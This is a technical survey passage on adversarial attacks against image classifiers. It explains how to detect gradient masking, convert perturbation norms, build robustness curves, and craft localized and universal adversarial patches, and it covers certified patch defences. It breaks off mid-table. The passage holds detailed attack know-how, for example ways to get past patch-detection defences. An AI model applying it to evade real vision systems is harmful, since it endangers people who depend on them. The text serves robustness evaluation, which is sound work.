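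Defensive distillation masked gradients by inflating the logits, but gradients can also vanish in networks without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in normally trained networks that classify marks on ballots, because their output probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that floating-point arithmetic rounded them to exactly those values. A modified loss solved the problem.

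The attacker can also follow the wrong gradient. In early experiments, Khan and colleagues attacked a loss that still contained a training term meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes. That term worked against the attack, so the network looked much more robust than it was.

An attack made on another network normally works less well than one that uses the target network's gradient. If it works better, the gradient is probably masked, and *Fluently Lying* (2026) calls this the primary sign of masking. Attacks that don't use the target network's gradient can serve the same purpose. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, Mosbach and colleagues tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from changes in the loss. It left 54.1% of images correctly classified, against 70.6% for default PGD. This was a clear warning of masking, although SPSA missed most of the weakness that the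 strongest PGD attack exposed.

Raising ε is a simpler test. With no limit on ε, the attacker could replace the race car with a photograph of a tiger, so if the attack still fails, the problem must lie in the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied a 400-step PGD attack with a large ε to defences that compress the image before classification. The attack broke all but one of them, and the paper therefore attributes that defence's apparent robustness to masking.

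One can also check the gradient numerically. *DRIFT* did this for its own defence on ImageNet by moving images slightly in random directions and comparing the measured slope of the loss with the slope predicted by the gradient. The two typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01, which the paper presents as evidence against gradient masking.

If those are absolute differences, the evidence is weak. The gradient had a median norm of 1.67, so the slope in a random direction in 150,528 dimensions is typically only 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.004, about as large as the errors. A check along the gradient, where the slope should be 1.67, would be more informative.

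### Six indicators and their fixes

Pintor and colleagues combine several of these checks into six indicators, each with a fix.

| Problem | How to detect it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the code cannot compute it | Use the logits, or treat the faulty component as the identity in the backward pass |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average the loss over many random variations |
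| Lost success | The last image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best image |
| Unfinished attack | D is at least 1% | Use more or longer steps |
| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Stuck attack | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

They first check the gradient on a few images, since a full attack is pointless if the gradient is unusable. After the attack, they check for the next three problems. They run the unlimited attack only if the original attack still fails and nothing else explains why. For a targeted attack, "adversarial" has to mean that the network outputs the target class. The noise test divides by the loss at the image, so when the loss is the logit gap, the test can give a false alarm if the gap is close to zero.

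Pintor and colleagues then repeated the evaluations of seven published defences with l∞ budgets, using 100 images for each defence. The table shows the share of images still classified correctly under the original attack, under Auto-PGD with two different losses, and after the fixes.

| Defence | Main problem | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
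| Defensive distillation | Zero gradient | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradient | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradient | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Too few steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | Steps not normalised | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
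| Deep neural rejection | Steps not normalised | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original attack on the diverse ensemble took 10 steps of 0.003 from the original image, so its perturbation could reach at most 0.030, just short of the ε limit of 0.031. With 100 steps, accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

Auto-PGD would have exposed four of the seven defences almost completely if the evaluator ran it with both losses and kept the better result. With cross-entropy alone, it would have made defensive distillation look almost perfect. Neither version was enough against the noisy gradients of k-winners-take-all or the JPEG defence, which needed attacks adapted to them. Averaging away noise also takes many queries, about 4,000 for a single gradient with the 2,000 random variations that Pintor and colleagues used.

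None of the indicators raised an alarm for an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy under attack, or for an undefended one whose accuracy fell to zero. Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove robustness.

They also tested six newer defences. Against each, Auto-PGD with an unlimited budget failed on at least two of ten images, and they conclude that the published accuracies are unreliable. These failures show that the attack gets stuck on some images, but not how many of those images have an adversarial example within 8/255, so the published accuracies may be only slightly too high.

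*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single procedure for detecting masking covers deterministic, random and multimodal models as well as AI agents. It also describes a newer source of false robustness in some defences that clean the image with a diffusion model before classifying it. A diffusion model is an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. Attacks on these defences had computed incorrect gradients through the cleaning steps, an error that a tool called DiffBreak now corrects.

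## How are perturbation sizes measured and matched?

An l2 norm depends on the units of the pixel values and on how many there are. The same change to a photograph can have a norm of 3, 13 or 765, depending on how the software scales its pixels, so published norms often need converting before anyone can compare them.

### Converting between pixel scales

Multiplying every pixel value by a constant multiplies the norm by the same constant. A norm of 3 on the scale 0 to 1 becomes 3 × 255 = 765 on the scale 0 to 255, and 6 on the scale −1 to 1. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the norm, because the constant cancels in the difference between the attacked and original images. Carlini's code keeps pixel values between −0.5 and 0.5, so its norms are the same as on the scale 0 to 1, which Carlini and Wagner use for all their results.

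Normalised inputs are the most likely source of mistakes. The standard deviations by which ResNet-18's preprocessing divides the colour channels are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. The channel means cancel, but the divisions make every change about 4.4 times larger:

normalised norm = √(‖δ_red‖₂²/0.229² + ‖δ_green‖₂²/0.224² + ‖δ_blue‖₂²/0.225²)

After normalisation, a norm of 3.0 on the scale 0 to 1 becomes 13.1 to 13.4, depending on which colours changed. An attack that applies ε = 3.0 to the normalised values by mistake allows a true norm of less than 0.69, which makes the network look far more robust than it is. The box constraint changes too, since normalised red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25. The simplest way to avoid both problems is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack only handles pixels between 0 and 1.

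### Allowing for resolution

Larger images have more values, and each of them adds to the norm. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of values n gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change per value:

RMS change = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

Multiplying by 255 expresses the result in grey levels, the steps of an 8-bit image file. The table converts some norms from the literature. The benchmark budgets are the ones Scionis and colleagues use as reference points.

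| Norm | Values per image | On the scale 0–1 | On the scale 0–255 | RMS change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner mean, MNIST, random target | 784 | 1.76 | 449 | 16 |
| Carlini-Wagner mean, CIFAR, random target | 3,072 | 0.33 | 84 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark budget, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 128 | 2.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner mean, ImageNet at 299 × 299, random target | 268,203 | 0.96 | 245 | 0.47 |
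| Benchmark budget, ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3.0 | 765 | 2.0 |

The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 allows a slightly larger change per value than the ImageNet budget of 3.0, although it is one sixth the size. At a constant RMS change, the l2 norm is proportional to the side length of the image, so 3.0 at 224 × 224 corresponds to 4.0 at 299 × 299.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the l2 norm by √n because the ImageNet defences it compares take inputs of different sizes. One of its l2 budgets is √0.001 ≈ 0.032, which is an RMS change of 8 grey levels. At 224 × 224, that is an ordinary norm of 12.3, four times the benchmark budget. Reading 0.032 as an ordinary norm would make the perturbation seem tiny.

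RMS change makes the units comparable, but not the classifiers. It also doesn't show how the change is distributed. At 224 × 224, a norm of 3.0 can mean three black pixels turned white or a change of 2 grey levels in every value. For a perturbation confined to part of the image, n should be the number of values in that part.

### Giving two attacks the same norm

The simplest way to compare a minimum-norm attack such as Carlini-Wagner with a fixed-budget attack such as PGD is to run the minimum-norm attack first and use the norm of its perturbation as the other attack's ε. If the image will be saved, this norm should be measured after rounding to 8-bit values. One can then compare the target's lead or probability at equal perturbation size. The race-car example matches the attacks this way at a norm of 1.875.

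A fair comparison depends on the confidence parameter κ. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner objective does not reward widening the target class's lead over the other classes, while PGD keeps widening it within the norm limit. The classifier will therefore usually be more confident in the target class under PGD than under Carlini-Wagner at the same norm.

With a κ too large to reach, both attacks try to make the gap as small as possible. Let δ* be the perturbation that minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c·gap(x + δ), and let δ be any other valid perturbation whose norm is no larger. Because δ* is the minimum,

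‖δ‖₂² + c·gap(x + δ) ≥ ‖δ*‖₂² + c·gap(x + δ*)

The first term on the left is no larger than the first term on the right, so gap(x + δ) can't be smaller than gap(x + δ*). This means no perturbation of that size or smaller gives the target a bigger lead. PGD with the logit gap as its loss and ε = ‖δ*‖₂ therefore has the same optimum. If one attack gives the target a larger lead, either it optimised better or PGD used a different loss.

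The comparison mostly can't show which attack needs the smaller perturbation. If PGD succeeds at a norm of 1.8, it might also have succeeded at 1.5. A failure is more informative because it means that PGD, with those settings, couldn't succeed at a norm where Carlini-Wagner did.

Matching works best image by image. If Carlini-Wagner needs norms of 1 and 3 on two images, giving PGD the mean, ε = 2, for both is too large for the first and too small for the second. Cinà and colleagues found that, of the libraries they tested, only AdvLib supports a separate ε for each image in its fixed-budget attacks. With other libraries, the user can attack the images one at a time.

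An equal budget also doesn't guarantee an equal norm, because PGD may leave part of its budget unused. *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) therefore compares perturbations at the same realised norm, the norm they actually have. Some of its other measurements use only images on which the attack succeeded under both conditions, so failures on hard images can't skew the comparison.

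### Searching for the smallest successful budget

To find out which attack needs less, one can turn the fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by running it repeatedly with different values of ε. Cinà and colleagues use this procedure for l2:

1. Run the attack with ε = 1.
2. If it fails, double ε and run it again. If it succeeds, halve ε and run it again. Continue until one budget has failed and another has succeeded.
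3. Try the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded, and repeat until the attack has had 10 runs.

Suppose the attack works on an image whenever ε is at least 1.3. The search tries 1, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.375, 1.3125, 1.281, 1.297, 1.305 and 1.301. The result, 1.301, is within 0.001 of the true threshold. If the threshold is instead 0.1, the search needs five runs to find an ε at which the attack fails, and the remaining five narrow the interval to a width of about 0.002.

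A search with ten runs of 1,000 fixed steps takes 20,000 queries per image, ten times as many as a single run. To keep the total at 2,000, Cinà and colleagues give each run about 100 steps, which makes each attack weaker.

Carlini and Wagner also searched over the budget ε when they compared their l∞ attack with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. For the iterative version, they kept the step size at 1/256 at every budget. Dong and colleagues also used a binary search. All such searches are reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. The larger budget still permits the same adversarial example, but if the step lengths differ, the attack can take another path and miss it.

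Scionis and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by letting the budget ε change during a single run. Their version of Auto-PGD, APGD_min, starts with a gradient-based estimate of the distance to the boundary, like the gap(x)/‖w‖₂ of the linear example. The attack shrinks ε towards the norm of the best perturbation found so far when the current image is adversarial, and enlarges ε otherwise. These adjustments get smaller as the run continues, and the step size changes in proportion to ε. In their experiments, a run took 500 steps, or 1,000 queries.

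### Robustness curves

Once an attack has found a distance d for each image, counting gives the robustness curve:

ρ(ε) = number of images with d > ε, divided by the number of all images

Images that the network misclassifies without any attack have d = 0, so the curve starts at the ordinary accuracy. With five images, one misclassified from the start and the others at distances of 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2, the curve starts at 80% and drops to 60% at ε = 0.4, 40% at 0.9, 20% at 1.5 and zero at 2.2. For a targeted attack, the corresponding curve shows the share of images that have not reached the target class, which isn't the same as accuracy.

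*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing measurements at one point with robustness curves. With a single ε, which of two networks looks more robust can depend on the value chosen. Suppose every image has a distance of 2 on network A, while on network B half the images have a distance of 1 and half a distance of 4. At ε = 1.5, A keeps 100% accuracy and B keeps 50%. At ε = 3, A has 0% and B still has 50%.

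In theory, the order of two classifiers by error can change any number of times as the budget grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that for any two disjoint finite lists of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that the first has the lower error at every budget on one list and the higher error at every budget on the other. It also gives two linear classifiers whose error curves cross under l2 but not under l∞. These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often real curves cross.

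Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy ranking of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks reversed as the perturbation size grew. Under l∞ attacks, the network trained with TRADES was more accurate at ε = 0.05, and the one trained with PGD was more accurate at ε = 0.15.

The 2026 experiments by Scionis and colleagues are much broader, covering 30 defended networks with 1,000 images for each. In one l2 comparison on CIFAR-10, a network trained against l∞ attacks kept 70.3% accuracy at the reference budget of 0.5, while a network trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together kept 58.9%, but the second network was more accurate at larger budgets. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under l2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under l∞.

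The rank changes are probably less dramatic than they sound. Under l∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of curves cross beyond the reference budget, so most of the rank changes on ImageNet must have occurred at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images affects the ranking more. At very large budgets, a few images that withstand the attack can determine a rank. The CIFAR-10 pair is stronger evidence, because a lead of 11 percentage points at the standard budget turned into a deficit.

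A single budget can also be too large to distinguish networks. At the l2 budget of 3.0, five of the ten ImageNet networks kept less than 5% accuracy, so the benchmark shows little difference between them, although their curves differ at smaller budgets.

To rank networks without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues measure the area under each curve. They divide it by the area for a hypothetical network whose distance for each image is the largest found on any real network. The ratio is 60.4% for the CIFAR-10 network trained against all three norms and 59.5% for the one trained against l∞ attacks.

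The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance over all images, counting misclassified ones as zero. In the example with five images, both are 1.0. The new ranking is therefore close to the mean norms that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017, and it shares the weakness of any mean. Networks A and B above have means of 2 and 2.5, so B ranks higher even if only perturbations below 2 matter. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where along the curve a network is robust, and advise looking at the curve as well.

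More queries can only lower a measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues use this to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries per image is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one without running the remaining queries. A stronger attack on the established defence could still change which defence ranks higher.

### What does an l2 norm say about visibility?

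Among perturbations of the same kind, larger ones are usually easier to see. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that process both images and text, people viewed a mix of altered and unaltered images. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

The same work shows how much visibility can vary at a fixed budget. Ten people each looked at 40 images made with four attacks, all at a budget of 16, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of those from a second attack, and only about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how many images looked clean. The budget appears to limit the largest change to any pixel value, so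 the l2 norms may have differed too.

Changes that are hard to see can still have a large l2 norm. Carlini and Wagner could give an ImageNet image any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which they call impossible to detect visually. If every value changes by one grey level, the l2 norm for a 299 × 299 image is 2.03, more than twice the mean of 0.96 for their l2 attack with random targets. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly shifting or rotating a photograph also produces a large norm, although people hardly notice the difference.

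The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the image around it. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) used a database of 1,080 images to which experimenters had added the same random noise at different strengths. The strength at which people could pick out the noisy image 75% of the time depended on the image. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) measured such thresholds for the patterns of change that computer models predicted would be most and least noticeable on the same image. If the l2 norm determined visibility, the thresholds for the two patterns would be equal. According to *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024), people's judgements of how severe these patterns looked varied substantially.

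Learned similarity measures match human judgement better than l2 does, but they also have limits. LPIPS, one of the best known, compares a neural network's internal representations of two images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested several measures against human judgements of attacked images and found that LPIPS with AlexNet was the best proxy. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations often overturn the results of such measures. *How Much Do l1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports two learned measures and warns that a lower score doesn't establish that people can't see the change.

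Removing the norm limit hasn't made attacks invisible either. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 human ratings of images from "unrestricted" attacks, whose changes to an image aren't limited by a pixel norm. People easily told these images from authentic photographs, although earlier papers had described the changes as imperceptible.

A perturbation can also be visible without changing what people think the picture shows. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people 224 × 224 images for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. They made the perturbations with different versions of ResNet-50, at l2 budgets of up to 30, or about 20 grey levels per value. At a budget of 30, perturbations made with an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, while those made with an adversarially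 trained network changed about 90% of them. In targeted attacks, people chose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

A budget of 30 is ten times the ImageNet benchmark budget, so this doesn't undermine results at 3.0. But it matters for robustness curves and areas that extend to very large budgets, where the evaluation may count an answer as the classifier's error even though most people would give the same answer.

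## How is an attack confined to one region of the image?

The attacks described so far can change every pixel. To confine one to a single region, such as the race car's license plate, the attacker gives each pixel value its own lower bound lᵢ and upper bound uᵢ:

inside the region: lᵢ = 0 and uᵢ = 1
outside the region: lᵢ = uᵢ = xᵢ

A box constraint gives each pixel value a lower and an upper bound. Outside the region, both bounds equal the original value, so the perturbation there is zero. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) used the constraint this way in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, and Demontis and colleagues later included it in their general formulation of evasion attacks. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)* implements it in a few lines of code, which copy the image into both sets of bounds, then overwrite a rectangle with 0 in the lower set and 1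 in the upper.

### Bounds and masks

Multiplying the perturbation by a mask has the same effect. Let Mᵢ be 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and let the attack optimise δ in

x + M ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies value by value. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to δᵢ is now Mᵢ times the derivative with respect to the pixel value, so the gradient is zero outside the region. With bounds instead of a mask, a gradient step may move an outside pixel, but the projection puts it back. Both versions search the same set of images and therefore have the same optimum.

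Masking the gradient before a step can still give different intermediate results from resetting the outside pixels after it. Suppose an attack takes a step of size 2ε across the whole image, rescales it to the budget ε, and only then resets the outside pixels. If the step is spread evenly, a region with 2.8% of the values keeps a perturbation of only about ε/6. Masking the gradient first avoids this loss.

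Carlini-Wagner can use the same bounds if the change of variables runs between them:

xᵢ + δᵢ = lᵢ + (uᵢ − lᵢ) · ½ · (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

For a frozen pixel, uᵢ − lᵢ is zero, so the pixel keeps its original value whatever wᵢ is. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is also zero, so Adam never changes wᵢ. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) instead applies the same mask to the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini-Wagner.

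Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible by freezing the rest. It runs the l2 attack, multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributes, and freezes the pixel that contributes least. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the l2 attack fails. The algorithm chooses the region, which can be a scatter of separate pixels.

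### The cost of confinement

In the linear model of the logit gap, a perturbation δ changes the gap from m to m − g·δ. If δ is zero outside the region, only the part of g inside it, written g_R, contributes. The best perturbation then points along g_R and closes the gap at a norm of m/‖g_R‖₂ instead of m/‖g‖₂. Confinement therefore multiplies the required norm by

‖g‖₂ / ‖g_R‖₂

If the gradient is spread evenly, confining the attack to a region with a share ρ of the values multiplies the distance to the boundary by 1/√ρ. The license-plate region in SecML's example measures 20 by 70 pixels, which is 4,200 of 150,528 values, or 2.8%, so the factor is about 6. With a gap of 12 and a gradient of norm 8, the distance grows from 1.5 to about 9.

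A real gradient is uneven, so the factor by which the perturbation must grow depends on the region. The required perturbation doubles if the region holds a quarter of the squared gradient norm, however few pixels it has, and grows by a factor of about 32 if the region holds a thousandth.

The change per pixel value grows faster than the norm, because a larger perturbation is spread over fewer values. If the gradient is spread evenly over the image, the root-mean-square change grows by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 36 for the plate. A norm of 1.5 over the whole image is a root-mean-square change of about one grey level, while a norm of 9 inside the plate is a change of about 35. The smallest trade-off constant c at which Carlini-Wagner succeeds also grows 36-fold, from 0.375 to about 13, so a constant tuned for the whole image will probably be too small for a patch.

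A very small region may be unable to hold the perturbation. A 10 by 10 pixel patch has 300 values, and even changing all of them from 0 to 1 gives a norm of only 17, while the attack in the example with the even gradient would need 34.

### Why patch attacks usually drop the norm bound

A change of 35 grey levels is easy to see, so a tight norm bound would rule out many effective patches and still leave the rest conspicuous. Most patch attacks therefore limit only the region that can change. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025), a paper on defences, states the usual assumption that the attacker may change the pixels in a small part of the image by any amount. The size of the patch then limits the attack in place of ε.

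SecML's patch example keeps an l2 bound but sets it to 5,000. The largest possible perturbation of the plate has a norm of 65, so the bound has no effect.

There are also practical arguments for allowing visible changes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, point out that many systems run without a person checking every input, and that people who notice a patch may take it for art. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, add that larger changes are more likely to survive being printed and photographed.

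### The iCub robot

Melis and colleagues developed their attack to test the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects people show it. The system crops the object to an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and a network pretrained on ImageNet turns the crop into 4,096 features. Support vector machines, one per object, then compute a score for each object from these features. They take little computation to retrain when the robot encounters a new object.

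Melis and colleagues used PGD with fixed steps and an l2 budget, which they raised gradually, and chose a different target class in each repetition. The attack follows the gradient through both parts of the system to lower the logit gap, using the support vector machines' scores in place of logits. The full data set contained 28 objects, four versions each of seven kinds such as cups and plates, and a reduced set had one object of each kind. Each object had 100 test images, for totals of 2,800 and 700.

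Accuracy fell at a similar rate for linear and nonlinear support vector machines. A third version rejected any image that no machine scored positively, and its accuracy fell more slowly. At small budgets its accuracy even rose, probably because slightly altered images were far from all training data, where the system rejected them. At larger budgets, the attacked images were close to training examples of another object, and rejection no longer helped. A stricter threshold improved robustness but also rejected more unaltered images.

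Melis and colleagues traced the weakness to the pretrained network, so retraining only the support vector machines can't fix it. Random changes with an l2 norm of 10 moved the features by 0.022 on average, while adversarial changes of the same norm moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far.

These results all come from attacks on the whole image. The evidence for the confined attack is a single photograph of a detergent bottle, which the system classified as a cup after the attack changed only the pixels of the label. The perturbation was easier to see than one spread over the whole image. Melis and colleagues suggest that someone could print the altered label as a sticker, but they didn't make one. The example shows that an attack can succeed while the box constraint keeps its changes inside one region, but it doesn't provide a success rate for confined attacks.

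### Position and shape

Under the linear model, a region's shape should matter only because it determines which pixels are included, and the best region should be the one with the largest gradient. In *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) compared a central square, a frame around the edge, and randomly scattered pixels, each at three sizes (about 17%, 28% and 45% of an ImageNet image). They attacked three networks and kept examples that also fooled a second network. The table shows the mean l2 norm for regions with about 17% of the pixels.

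| Network attacked → network also fooled | Whole image | Centre | Random pixels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 6.39 | 5.33 | 7.41 | 10.1 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 3.62 | 3.41 | 4.43 | 4.64 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 3.76 | 2.79 | 3.81 | 4.32 |

Attacks needed the least change when confined to the centre and the most when confined to the frame, which makes sense for photographs with the main object in the middle. Attacks on random pixels needed less change than attacks on the frame, so a connected region is no advantage in itself.

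The smallest perturbation confined to a region can't be smaller than the smallest unrestricted one, since the unrestricted attack could use the same pixels. The title's claim that confinement *reduces* the norm seems to contradict this and the derivation above, but this attack doesn't look for the smallest perturbation. It changes every permitted value by 0.004 in each iteration, so a single step has a norm of about 1.6 on the whole image, which is too large, and only 0.6 in the small central square.

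The averages for confined attacks also leave out examples that no longer fooled the second network. When the attack was confined to 17% of the pixels, between 52% and 73% of the examples still fooled that network, depending on the pair of networks. At 45% of the pixels, the range was 75% to 83%. If the omitted examples were the harder ones, these averages are too low.

Most evaluations place the patch in a fixed spot or test various positions on only a few images, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025). Its benchmark, PatchMap, moves ready-made patches across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in steps of two pixels, at sizes of 50, 25 and 10 pixels. The largest size has 7,744 positions per image.

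### One image or any image

A patch optimised for a single photograph can exploit the details of that photograph, which makes it powerful but fragile. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised patches near the corners of 299 by 299 pixel images, where they were unlikely to cover the main object. Each patch was 42 by 42 pixels, or 2% of the image. The attack made the target the top class in 91% of cases on Inception v3, but shifting a patch by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence.

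These patches weren't valid images, because Karmon and colleagues let the pixel values go outside the range from 0 to 1. They compare this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye.

A universal patch, by contrast, has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Brown and colleagues choose the patch p that maximises

the average of log p_t(A(p, x, l, r)) over images x, positions l and transformations r

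Here A scales and rotates the patch according to r, then inserts it into image x at position l, and p_t is the probability of the target class. In each iteration, the attack draws a new image, position and transformation, and takes a gradient step on the patch alone. The patch can't depend on the exact pixels around it, so it has to contain strong evidence for the target class by itself.

Brown and colleagues trained patches on five ImageNet networks together, on one network alone, and on four networks with the fifth held back for testing. They tested each patch size on 400 images, placing the patches at random positions. According to Karmon and colleagues, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time on the networks it was trained on. A patch disguised with a tie-dye pattern had to cover about 35%. Both kinds did far better than a photograph of a real toaster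 pasted into the scene.

Karmon and colleagues also made universal patches, using random images and positions but no scaling or rotation. Success depended heavily on the target class. Patches for "baseball" worked in 98% of attempts on pictures of minivans, while patches for "volcano" worked in 9%. They suspect that classes defined by a large overall shape are harder to fit into a small patch than those with a distinctive texture.

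Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) published ten ready-made universal patches in *ImageNet-Patch* for testing other networks, because making one takes a lot of computation. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels, 5% of the area of a 224 by 224 image, and targets a different class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They optimised the patches on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, using 20 images, shifts of up to 68 pixels and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. They kept the size fixed, so the patches were not optimised to withstand changes of scale. The table shows how often the target became the top class.

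| Patch | Network tested | Share of image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, one image and position, values outside 0–1 allowed | Inception v3 | 2% | 91% |
| LaVAN, universal, values outside 0–1 allowed | Inception v3 | 2% | 89% |
| LaVAN, universal, valid values only | Inception v3 | 2% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet-Patch | ResNet-18 (used in training) | 5% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet-Patch | Inception v3 (not used) | 5% | 10.6% |
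| ImageNet-Patch | Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s (not used) | 5% | 0.3% to 0.5% |

The adversarially trained networks hardly ever chose the attacker's class, but the patch still lowered their accuracy, in one case from 62.5% to 49.5%. Part of that loss may be unrelated to the attack, since any opaque square hides some of the picture.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested the same patches on ten classifiers. The patches produced the target class on 46.1% of images with ResNet-18 and 7.0% with ResNet-50, but only 0.7% with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Adding random noise to the patched images raised the rates to 78.3%, 27.7% and 4.1%. The noise presumably obscures the real object more than it weakens the patch.

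Small patches can fool a vision transformer when they are made for it. The patches in ImageNet-Patch came from three older networks of a different design, so they are a much easier test and don't show that transformers resist patches. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision transformer on 500 ImageNet images, with one patch per image. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, 0.5% of the image, cut accuracy to 14.6%. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, 2% of the image, cut it to zero. These attacks were easier because they were untargeted, but even the larger patch was less than half the size of those in ImageNet-Patch.

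Researchers disagree about why small patches work. Brown and colleagues believe a patch is far more salient to the network than any real object and so outweighs the rest of the scene. Karmon and colleagues tested this by following the gradient from patched images back to the correct label. Much of the change required was outside the patch, and in some cases almost none of it was inside. This is weaker evidence against the salience explanation than it looks, because the gradient shows where a small change to the current image would have the most effect. A patch that dominates the output may have a small gradient because small changes don't weaken it.

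### Patch defences that look for the patch

Some defences try to find the patch and remove it before classification, but an inconspicuous patch can get past them. *IAP* (2025) optimises the position and visibility of a patch, and tests it against six such defences with "toaster" as the target. Against one of them, SAC, it succeeded every time, while the best rival attack succeeded 11.6% of the time. Brown and colleagues' patch succeeded between 0% and 46.8% of the time, depending on the defence.

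IAP's patches were made for the undefended classifier, so an attack that also took the defence into account could do even better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) ran such adaptive attacks on object detectors. The attacks easily bypassed SAC, but a defence called PAD held up relatively well. DIFFender, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, also did better than some others, according to the paper because the model's randomness makes the attack harder to optimise. As with the random defences discussed earlier, the attack may just need more averaging.

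Attackers don't always need gradients. *STROKE* (2026) covers about 2% of an ImageNet image with thin structures and uses only the classifier's outputs, from up to 10,000 queries per image. PatchGuard, a defence against patch attacks, lowered the attack's success rate and made it use many more attempts, but didn't stop it entirely.

### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences prove that no patch up to a given size can change the result, whatever its content. Many build on PatchCleanser, from 2022, which covers parts of the image with masks. The masks are placed so that, wherever a patch of the assumed size is, at least one mask covers it completely. An image is certified if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

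The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. An attacker adds a patch to a certified image. Some mask M hides it completely, which leaves exactly the same picture as masking the original image. The network therefore gives the right label, and still does when the defence adds any second mask.
2. A mask that misses the patch may lead to a wrong label. Adding M as the second mask restores the right one, and this disagreement exposes the error.
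3. The defence returns the label that stays the same under every second mask.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that masking takes 666 forward passes per image, which is the number needed to apply 36 masks singly and in all 630 pairs. The network also has to recognise partly hidden objects. On traffic signs, standard PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of images with a ResNet-50, but training the network on masked images raised this to 60.0%.

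PatchCleanser certifies clean test images in advance, but someone running the system doesn't know whether an incoming image already contains a patch. If it does, the mask that hides the patch changes the label, so the check for agreement fails and the image gets no certificate. MRCert, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, uses up to four masks at once and can certify the corrected label of a patched image. The table shows results on ImageNet for patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The last column shows how many images keep their certificate under any such patch.

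| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified in advance | Certified even when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | impossible |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
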